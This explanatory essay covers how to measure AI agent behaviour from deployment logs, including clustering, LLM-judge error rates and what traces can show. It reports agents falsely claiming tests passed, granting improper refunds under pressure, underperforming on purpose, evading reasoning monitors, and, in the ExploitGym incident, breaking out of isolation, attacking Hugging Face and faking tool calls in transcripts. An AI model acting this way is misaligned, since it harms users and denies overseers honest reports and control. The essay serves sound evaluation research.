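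After step 2, the team had a group of similar summaries. Naming the group in step 3 made a claim about the agent that nobody has tested. Some of the 400 exports may have worked until another service went down. Overstatements that no user noticed would have produced quite different summaries, so they are probably in other groups. Many clustering methods also put each conversation in only one group, so an overstatement in the middle of a long session about databases would be counted under databases. The true rate could be well above or well below 4%.

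The question the model answers in step 1 matters just as much. If it had been "What did the user want?", the summaries would have left out the agent's reports, and no group about overstatement could have formed.

Educational researchers faced this problem earlier. According to Goldhammer and colleagues, researchers can treat membership of a cluster as a sign of something such as a particular solution strategy only if they have a theory of why people using that strategy would behave that way. Mislevy and colleagues discuss a study that clustered pupils' actions in a video game about adding rational numbers. The clusters picked out important features of how pupils played, but the study had no model of how those features depend on an underlying attribute. It therefore gave no measure of how strong the evidence was or what it meant outside the game.

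A name like "transparency" is riskier than one like "web development". A reader can check whether "web development" fits by reading the conversations, but that won't settle whether "transparency" fits, because transparency is much closer to a construct.

The economists Melissa Dell and Ashesh Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, suggest checking first whether a cluster of sessions is real and then whether its name is right. A real cluster should reappear in a different sample, with a different embedding model and with a different clustering method. To check the name, people can read a small sample and see whether the cluster behaves as the name implies. If the 400 sessions really contain overstated work, their users should undo the agent's changes more often than other users do.

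A group can easily pass the first check and fail the second. Sessions with angry users may cluster together every time, whatever made the users angry. Asking several language models to name the group is not much help either, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. (Whether a model can label single transcripts accurately is a further problem.)

The data-first method can still turn up things that nobody thought to look for, an advantage that is hard to get any other way. A team that counts only false claims about tests would miss the agent that Yang and colleagues describe, which passed its tests and then pushed the result to the wrong repository.

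### Starting from what people need to know

The opposite approach starts with the people a system will affect. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure in which evaluators interview those who will buy, use, oversee or otherwise be affected by the system, and read the relevant policies and records. They sort the concerns they hear into named constructs and list what someone could observe for each. The resulting "context brief" also separates questions that evaluators can answer using model outputs from those that require observation in the workplace.

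Holmes and colleagues give the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants, with a chatbot that its staff can ask about candidates. They map the concern "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" to the construct of productivity. Another concern is whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills, which they map to over-reliance.

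In the first of these mappings, the name is broader than the concern behind it, because productivity covers much more than rework. The label "overstates completed work" was likewise broader than the summaries behind it. Here, though, the evaluators still have the original question and can go back to the person who asked it.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes context specification the first of six stages and follows one construct through all of them. The concern in its example is that teachers and students might let an educational chatbot make their decisions. When the evaluators design the study, they narrow this to changes in how people review content and defer judgements. They then run trials with teachers from different schools and with different levels of experience. They use the quizzes, the chatbot transcripts and a record of what the teacher did next to see,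 among other things, whether a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. After the analysis, they explain the findings to the people who raised the concern. The last stage is routine monitoring, whose targets come mainly from the constructs of the first stage, with some exploratory signals added to catch surprises.

In this scheme a log is one source among several, because it can miss relevant behaviour. In the classroom example, if a teacher prints the quiz and corrects it in pencil, her corrections don't appear in the chatbot's log, so from the log alone she looks the same as a teacher who never checks anything.

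The main objection is the effort required. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the work is slower than running test scripts and may be beyond many teams acting alone. They also argue that the framework improves several kinds of validity, but they support this with the worked example rather than a trial. And interviews can only reveal concerns that somebody already has.

Still, a few interviews could save the team with agents A and B a lot of trouble. A developer who uses the agents may only want to know whether she can merge a change without checking it again. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a false report comes from bluffing or from a tool result that the software cut short. She needs accurate reports, and accuracy is much easier to measure than honesty.

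### Discovering on one sample and measuring on another

Each approach compensates for the other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Dell and Rambachan divide measurement into discovery, definition and observation. They recommend finding a pattern in one sample and measuring it in another. The team needs the same safeguard when it searches many signals for one that favours B.

The team could put half of its users in each sample, so that the same person's habits don't appear in both. In the first half, clustering might find sessions in which an agent ran only three tests but reported results for the whole suite. The team would then ask developers whether this matters to them, write a definition, decide how to classify borderline cases, and state what else should be true if the definition is a good one. It would open the second half only after finishing these steps, and then count the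 sessions that fit the definition.

This protects the team against coincidences but not against a bad definition. Both halves passed through the same logging software, so a tool that cuts off long test results would produce the same spurious pattern in each. The team also needs another kind of evidence, such as a designed task where running the whole test suite is slow and tedious. Mislevy and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for educational tests, in which patterns from one version lead to better tasks in the next.

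Choosing a definition is harder now that researchers can try so many. A researcher might once have had the resources to code transcripts in only one way, but a language model can easily apply twenty coding schemes. In *Construct Validity*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) propose a way to make use of these options. The researcher lists the candidate definitions, states in advance how a good measure should behave, discards the candidates that don't behave that way, and reports the conclusion under each remaining definition.

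Suppose the team sets two requirements for its measure of false reporting. Across sessions, the measure's correlation with the length of the closing message must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. And if the team instructs a copy of an agent to exaggerate, the copy must score at least half a standard deviation higher than the original. The figures below are invented.

| What counts as a false report | Correlation with message length | Increase for the exaggerating copy (standard deviations) | B's rate minus A's (percentage points) |
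|---|---|---|---|
| Stating that tests passed when none ran | 0.10 | 0.9 | −2 |
| The above, plus hints such as "everything works now" | 0.20 | 1.1 | +1 |
| All of the above, plus silence after an edit | −0.50 | 0.6 | +5 |

The third definition fails the first requirement. The other two meet both requirements but give opposite rankings of the two agents. The team can therefore report only that B's rate is between two points lower and one point higher than A's, before allowing for sampling error. A team that had tried only the first definition would have reported that B was more honest.

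It could also have tried all three and published the one it liked. Dell and Rambachan worry about this, and cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from social science in which rewording the prompt could make virtually any result statistically significant. Listing the definitions and requirements beforehand makes such a search harder to hide.

The comparison has limits even when labelling is cheap. It can only rank definitions that someone has thought of. Its requirements also need justification, and if the theory behind them is weak, a good definition may fail them. The measures used for checking need some validation too, though Dell and Rambachan accept that validation has to stop somewhere. They prefer a few well-measured requirements to a dense network of doubtful ones.

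The team's first requirement ruled out the third definition because silent agents write short messages, but anyone who sides with Parikh on silence would reject the requirement instead. More transcripts won't settle that disagreement. Truong and colleagues similarly leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because the correct response there depends on context and values. The team would do better to ask the developers who read the reports whether an agent that changes their files and says nothing has misled them.

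## Can behaviour in transcripts be labelled accurately enough to count?

Suppose the team with agents A and B has defined a false report and now needs someone to read the sessions and mark those that contain one. People can do this for a few hundred sessions but not for 100,000, so the team will probably use an LLM judge for most of them. The judge will make mistakes, and the team needs to know how many and of what kind before it calculates a rate from the labels.

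### From a rubric to a label

The judge works from a rubric, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines as an ordinary-language procedure for deciding whether a log shows some behaviour and how strongly. The team's rubric might count a session if the agent says in its closing message that the tests passed but the list of calls contains no test run.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure: define the purpose, assemble the logs, read some of them, refine the question, build the judge, validate it and use the results. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

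In their worked example, agents attempted 40 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each and did worse than expected. The researchers read some transcripts and found agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed clear refusals that were worded differently. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent balks but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). The judge read whole transcripts, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the judge sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

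To validate a judge, researchers compare its labels with a person's on a sample of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every category the judge uses, including the sessions it didn't flag. For subjective features, they also recommend several raters, who ideally don't see the judge's answers. In the example, one researcher labelled the sample alone, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. The judge chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. For detecting whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real refusals the judge caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

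These scores are excellent but should be read with care. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but credits the scores to another model, Sonnet 4. The researchers also used the validation results to widen the definition of indirect refusal, then checked the revised judge against their validation set again. The team should instead keep a fresh sample for the final check, as it does when choosing a definition. It is unclear how large that sample should be. Dubois and colleagues used a quarter of their data and list the question as open.

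### Two kinds of error

Sensitivity is how often the judge flags sessions that contain the behaviour, and specificity is how often it does not flag sessions that lack it. If 50 sessions contain a false report and the judge flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90. If another 950 sessions contain no false report and it flags 19 of them, its specificity is 0.98.

Both measures treat the human label as the truth. Researchers who only want to know how well two raters agree often report a chance-corrected statistic instead, because two raters who rarely flag anything will agree on most sessions whatever they are looking for. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

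κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a judge each flag 20 sessions out of 1,000, and 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 sessions, or 98%. They would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A judge that never flagged anything would also agree with the person on 98% of sessions, but its kappa would be zero. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings.

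Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. This isn't an estimate for the field, because he picked the papers partly to illustrate known problems and five of them had no ratings to report on. He also cites a study in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.432 for a panel of three models. For matching fixed strings of text it was 0.049, which is barely better than chance. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o-mini, but the team would have to check this on its own rubric.

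Caban tested his own coding by having three language models code all 55 papers too. Agreement among the four raters (alpha) was 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the paper's design. The team can expect a similar gap, with lower agreement on whether "everything looks good now" claims that the tests passed than on whether a test command ran.

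The models also had to quote the sentence each answer was based on, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking judges for quotations because judges sometimes report things that aren't there. Caban's result suggests that a program should then check that every quotation appears in the transcript.

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose, for illustration, that B gives a false report in one session out of a thousand, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. For 100,000 sessions, these figures give the following counts.

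| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No false report | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1,089 of 100,000 sessions, or about 1.09%, which is almost eleven times the true rate of dishonest sessions. Only 90 of those flags, or about 8%, are correct. Most are wrong, even though the judge misjudges only 1% of honest sessions, because there are 999 honest sessions for every dishonest one.

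If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the rate. Correct flags and false alarms together make up the flagged rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and is standard in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval. In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

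If the flagged rate is still 1.09% but specificity is really 0.985, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1), or about −0.46%, which is impossible. The result is negative because a judge with that specificity would flag about 1.5% of sessions even if B never misreported anything, and this judge flagged only 1.09%.

A validation sample of ordinary size is too small to distinguish a specificity of 0.99 from one of 0.985. Among 400 honest sessions, the judge would raise about four false alarms at 0.99 and six at 0.985. To know specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, which is half the true rate, the team would have to label roughly 150,000 honest sessions by hand, which would remove most of the need for the judge.

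*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guess. Here the denominator is a good value, 0.89, and the trouble comes from the numerator, which is the tiny difference between the 1.09% that the judge flagged and the 1% that the team expects as false alarms.

The correction works much better for common behaviours. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for security flaws in "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. Its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%, and the correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%. Lowering the specificity by half a point, as in the example above, would reduce the corrected estimate to about 26.0%.

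Sensitivity is even harder to measure when the behaviour is rare, because the ten cases the judge missed are somewhere among 98,911 unflagged sessions. Suppose the team follows the advice to sample from every category and reads 200 flagged sessions and 200 unflagged ones. It will find about 17 false reports, almost certainly all in the flagged sessions, and may conclude that the judge misses nothing. If it forgets that flagged sessions are heavily overrepresented in its sample, it will also estimate specificity at about 0.52. Weighting each group by its real size brings specificity back to 0.99, but it can't correct the sensitivity estimate if the sample contains no missed cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader judge first and reviewing its flags by hand, or adding synthetic transcripts. However, a judge may detect invented false reports more easily than real ones.

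A judge can also miss most failures in live use. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge's sensitivity to known failure patterns was only about 0.2. In one part of the study it flagged nothing, and the correction is useless there. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is very weak evidence of the true rate.

### Comparing two agents with one judge

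The team mostly wants to compare the agents, and a judge that errs equally often on both should still rank them correctly on average. But false alarms make the relative difference between the agents look much smaller. If A's true rate is 0.2% and B's is 0.1%, the same judge as before would flag 1.18% of A's runs and 1.09% of B's. A misreports twice as often as B but is flagged only 8% more often.

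A small difference in the judge's accuracy between agents A and B can then reverse their ranking. If specificity is 0.99 for A but 0.988 for B, perhaps because B writes longer closing messages, B's flagged rate rises to 1.29% and B looks worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a team can reuse one set of accuracy figures for several models only if the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

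Researchers don't always test whether a judge's error rates hold across all the data they are used to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's accuracy on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers and used the result to correct rates across 65,704 pairs. The sample was built around AI reviews and included no pairs where both comments came from humans, but the full set did. The paper describes the assumption that the same error rates apply to those pairs as plausible but untested. Validating the judge on each agent separately avoids this assumption.

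For a rare behaviour, using the judge as a filter makes more sense. People read the 1,089 flagged sessions and confirm 90, and the team reports that at least 0.09% of B's logged sessions contained a false report. This figure is still too low because it excludes the cases the judge missed. But the human review removes the false alarms, and the comparison between A and B now depends mainly on whether the judge catches a similar share of both agents' false reports.

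### What agreement with people leaves open

All of this arithmetic depends on the human labels being right. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were. The model's scores correlated with the humans' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. The model and the humans agreed partly because both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

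People may also disagree too much for their labels to serve as a standard. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health. Their ratings had an alpha of −0.203, which is less agreement than chance would predict. He thinks this shows that nobody had defined the construct well enough. Claims about tests are easier to label if the labeller reads the list of tool calls, not just the final message.

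Even if the human labels are correct, the judge may match them by using the wrong cues. For example, it might flag closing messages that sound boastful. If A's false reports are usually boastful and its accurate ones are not, the judge's labels will closely match the human labels on A's sessions, but it will miss most of B's false reports if B writes them in a modest tone.

Pita cites a similar case, in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that sociologists had developed. For ten of the codes, the errors varied with who was speaking. For example, errors in coding low educational ambition differed between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, enough to reverse the apparent relationship. An ordinary classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one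 code, so the task was probably not too difficult.

Pita calls an instrument "theory-naive" if it reaches its labels without testing the conditions set by the construct's theory. Such an instrument lacks what Messick called substantive evidence, though here the evidence concerns the judge rather than the agent. To detect this problem, Pita proposes grain calibration. A researcher splits the construct into yes-or-no questions, and the judge model answers each one and quotes a supporting passage. The researcher then fits a rule, usually a logistic regression, that predicts human labels from the answers, and checks whether the weights make sense. If they don't, the researcher revises the questions and repeats the process.

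The team's questions might be whether the closing message states that tests passed, whether that statement describes the current code and not a plan, and whether the record lacks a test run that would support it. All three should affect the label. If the fitted rule puts nearly all its weight on the first question and none on the third, the labels follow claims of success whether or not they are true. The researcher would also compare the rule with a single prompt that asks for the label directly. If the single prompt's labels match people's labels much better, they may depend on a cue that the questions leave out.

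Grain calibration is so far an untested proposal, and the paper has no original data, though Pita promises a demonstration on the coding of moral language in a later paper. The procedure has some obvious difficulties. The weights show which answers predict the human labels but not how the model arrived at them, so a boastful tone could still influence the third answer. The quotation rule doesn't help much with the third question either, because no passage shows that something never happened. An ordinary program that searches the list of calls would be more reliable. Pita also accepts that a mistaken theory would give a good measure of the wrong construct.

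The team could test the judge more directly, following another experiment that Pita describes. Researchers suspected that some language models judged whether one sentence followed from another by counting shared words, so they wrote cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models scored below 10% on these cases, while human experts scored 97%. The team could take a session with a false report, insert a passing test run before the closing message, and see whether the judge withdraws its flag. It could also make the closing message in the original session sound modest without changing what it claims, in which case the judge should still flag it.

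Researchers in other fields seldom validate this thoroughly. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. Convergent validation, which compares the model's output with another measure of the same concept, was the most common kind, used in 39 tasks.

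Some of the comparisons with human labels were also weak. Desai and colleagues mention papers that checked the model against very small human-labelled samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. In one prompt, they asked the model whether a post was "offensive" without saying what that meant.

Some researchers also discarded texts that the model refused to process. Doing the same with safety logs could greatly understate the share of harmful sessions, because the sessions a model judge refuses to process may be the most harmful ones.

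In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about LLM judges generally: the usual final check shows only whether scores match a chosen reference. They offer 45 questions for people who build judges. One is whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge. Answering it would have drawn attention to the revised refusal category in Dubois and colleagues' example.

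### Do errors multiply?

Labelling is only one stage at which a score can go wrong. Caban offers a model for combining the stages in benchmarks where one program generates tasks, another simulates users and a third judges the results. V₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended capability. V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones. V₃ is how well the judge agrees with an independent reference. Each runs from 0 to 1, and Caban puts a ceiling on the validity of the whole:

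V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

One of Caban's examples concerns the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. He takes V₁ as 0.62, V₂ as 0.88 and V₃ as 0.50, which multiply to about 0.273. He says anyone with a result of 0.30 or less should redesign the evaluation before making any claim about deployment.

The multiplication is right, but the inputs are poorly supported. The 0.62 comes from an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, although the example is about retail. The 0.88 comes from a measured gap of 11.7% between simulated and real users. Caban makes clear that the 0.50 is hypothetical. τ-bench uses a fixed rule to compare the final state of a database with the expected one, so there is no second rater to agree with. For a similar reason, he gives no V₃ and no total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examines.

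The model also assumes that failures at different stages are independent. Suppose each of three stages spoils 20 of 100 sessions. If the failures are independent, about 51 sessions survive all three stages (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). But 80 survive if every stage spoils the same 20 sessions, and only 40 survive if no session is spoiled twice.

Caban worries that if one company's models do all three jobs, their shared biases could make the true validity lower than the product of the separately measured values. He says that the product remains an upper limit even then. But when failures fall on the same sessions, as in the case where 80 survive, the true validity is well above the product. This could easily happen in deployment logs, where long, messy sessions are probably both the most likely to lose events and the hardest to judge. Caban calls his formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem.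 It is a useful warning that several moderate losses can add up to a large one, but the team shouldn't use it to calculate anything.

Logs of real use have no task generator or simulated users. The team could measure its combined error directly by reconstructing a random sample of sessions from fuller records, such as users' repositories, and comparing the final labels with what happened.

### Finding the step that went wrong

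Developers who want to fix an agent also need to know where in a trace the fault occurred, which is much harder to label. In the Who&When dataset, people marked the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original study reported finding the exact step in only 25.5% of runs in one part of the dataset and 8.8% in the other. Even these figures can overstate how well a method works, because if the marked steps tend to fall at similar points in the runs, a program can score well by always guessing that point. The 2026 paper therefore reports only how far a method beats such a guess.

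A 2026 successor, Who&When Pro, gets its labels by experiment. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, says it was built by inserting a controlled error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, from 26 benchmarks. The method is a real improvement because the labels no longer depend on a reader's opinion of what went wrong. But inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, and the dataset leaves out every error from which the agent recovered.

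A run may also have no single faulty step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Natural runs can be messier, with several errors each. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset, TRAIL, in which people found 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. Labelling also depends on how much the labeller can see. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites improvements of up to 76.5% when methods received full traces instead of the agents' outputs alone.

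Suppose that in the invoicing example, an earlier tool result had been cut short, misleading the agent into thinking the tests had already run. A labeller could blame the cut-off result, the agent's decision not to run the tests, or its closing message. The team can count the false report without deciding which was at fault, but a developer needs to know which to fix to prevent another.

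## Do traces show how the system reached its result?

If agent B reports that all tests pass when it has run none, it may be bluffing, or the software may have misled it by truncating a tool result. The report counts as false either way, but only bluffing would indicate dishonesty. To tell these cases apart, the team needs evidence that a score comes from the process the construct specifies, which Messick called substantive evidence.

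Examiners face the same difficulty. A pupil can solve 3x + 5 = 20 by rearranging the equation or by trying numbers until one fits. Both methods earn full marks, but only rearranging demonstrates the algebra that the examiner wants to test. If the pupil thinks aloud, the examiner can hear which method she is using, but talking may change how she works. Response times are easier to collect. A very fast answer may be a guess, but the meaning of a response time depends on the task.

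A trace seems to offer similar evidence about an AI agent without extra effort. It lists what the agent did and often includes reasoning the model wrote while working.

### What log reading found in a benchmark

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that a benchmark score can't be trusted until someone has read the logs to see how the agents achieved it. The paper collects cases in which reading the logs revealed something that couldn't be seen from the score.

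| What goes wrong | Threats | Example from logs |
|---|---|---|
| The score overstates capability | Looking up answers, taking shortcuts, tampering with the evaluation software | Web agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied its answers |
| The score understates capability | Deliberate underperformance, missing tools and other obstacles, faulty grading, refusals that count as failures | Installing missing software packages raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
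| The score is a poor guide to real use | Limits of the software around the model, tight budgets, recurring obstacles such as pop-ups, useful partial work that earns no marks, poor quality of "correct" output | Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs |
| A good score hides unsafe conduct | Costly actions, broken rules, dangerous reasoning | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount |

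The paper recommends four principles for reading logs. First, evaluators should choose which of these threats to investigate, because that determines how much proof they need. Someone looking for deleted databases needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry mostly about missing others. Second, evaluators should check that the log contains the information needed to answer their question. For example, nobody can say whether an agent cheated without seeing its full instructions. Third, they should check their labels against human judgement on a fresh sample. Fourth, they should compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, cheating hasn't inflated the score. The paper warns against claiming, without an experiment, that a behaviour causes success or failure.

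The researchers tried this on the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, uses a booking database and must follow a written policy. They searched logs from 13 models for tasks that agents almost never completed and on which the stronger models did relatively worse, since this pattern suggests a fault in the task. Two LLM judges then compared failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

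The benchmark's score is the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Averaged over the models, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once the researchers excluded the faulty tasks. The score on the excluded tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%, so much of the agents' apparent weakness or unreliability came from faulty tasks.

Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail would raise the score whether or not the tasks were faulty, so the 40.0% depends on the judgement that these were. That judgement has some independent support, since a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25. The LLM judges alone would have been unreliable, as GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound. The judges' rubric also skipped every run that the benchmark had marked as a success, so it could only raise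 scores, even though, as Caban pointed out, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

The researchers also used the logs to measure how often agents gave in to pressure from customers, which the score leaves out. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. A judge marked the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The paper concludes that some agents with good scores would probably fail catastrophically with customers who argue. This is a lot to conclude from 13 tasks with simulated customers. The rubric also blames pressure for any violation that follows it and gives the customer what he asked for. Repeating the tasks with a customer who asks only once would test that assumption.

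Some people object that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still succeeded. The paper replies that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. A more practical objection is that log analysis needs evaluating too. Someone has to evaluate the judge, and then whatever evaluated the judge, and the money might be better spent on more tasks. The paper replies that spotting one behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still read transcripts competently. It adds that reading a few logs closely is more useful than additional runs. The τ-Bench case only partly supports this reply, because the researchers ended this chain of evaluations by checking all 50 tasks themselves, which they couldn't have done with 100,000 sessions.

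### What carries over to deployment logs

Deployment logs lack the answer key that the judges used to recognise a faulty task and the shared tasks that the researchers used to decide where to look. They usually also lack any record of which runs succeeded. Checks against a written rule are the easiest to apply to these logs. Suppose B's operator has forbidden it to delete a branch of the code without asking. A complete log would contain the rule, the deletion and everything B wrote to the user beforehand. A few deletions without asking would be enough to establish a problem, even if nobody knew whether the rest of the work was right.

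The warning about causes is even more important for deployment logs. If B makes more false reports in sessions where commands have failed, the failures may be making B more likely to bluff. But difficult projects may also produce both failed commands and confusing test results that B misreads, and the team can't rerun its users' sessions to find out which explanation is right.

### Actions, statements and reasoning

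A trace contains the actions that the surrounding software recorded, the agent's statements about its actions, and the model's written reasoning. These differ greatly in what they can establish.

Recorded actions are usually the best evidence of what happened. They can also show that an agent reached a right answer by a wrong process, such as "fixing" a bug by copying the repair from a later version of the same project. But they don't establish which information the agent relied on. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can lead the agent to act, but it isn't a good reason for the action.

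Recorded actions can also be false. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, or "flag". Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

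The investigators found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Some agents eventually found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, although they could have missed subtler ones.

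Where the software keeps its records affects whether an agent can change them. Agents edited log files within their own working environment, but this didn't change the transcripts, because OpenAI's software logged those separately. The faked calls did reach the transcripts, because the agents had altered the output before the software recorded it. Separate storage therefore protects a record from later editing but doesn't prevent the software from recording false output. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed had a reported way to detect altered traces.

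The agent's own statements are much weaker evidence of what it did than the recorded calls, so the team compares its reports about tests with those calls. A statement about motive, such as "I skipped the tests to save time", has no recorded call to compare it with.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The model may not have reached its answer in the way this text describes, even though the text looks like a think-aloud report. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects what determined the output. One test is to add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer but doesn't mention the hint in its explanation, the explanation has left out the reason the answer changed.

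Even imperfect reasoning text can be useful. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. But it also cites work from the same year in which models deliberately underperformed without a reasoning monitor catching them. In another 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called this form of oversight valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

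OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

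The same overview reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment. It may be right, but half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour only if the monitor catches the same share of it in both models. OpenAI doesn't say how much the flags depended on reasoning text. If they depended on it heavily, part of the difference could be due to Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour in its reasoning.

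Incriminating reasoning in a trace is therefore more informative than its absence. If an agent writes that it will invent a test result and then does so, the team has good evidence that it was bluffing. But an agent that invents a result may be bluffing even if it never wrote that it would.

### What the record leaves out

A missing record can mislead as much as a false one. Solozobov quotes a 2026 paper on auditing agents which found that error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing from logs or poorly represented. Suppose B asks the developer for permission to skip the tests, and he agrees through a pop-up that the software doesn't log. The trace would show that B skipped the tests but not that it had permission.

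He proposes to score whether an evaluation's records are sufficient to reconstruct the decision that its safety claim is about. His scheme has eight properties, each scored from 0 to 1:

- whether the records show the agent's action
- whether they show what permissions it had
- what any monitor could see
- which policy applied at the time
- who or what was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
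- whether the evidence is enough for the claim
- whether the agent's awareness of being tested could have affected its behaviour

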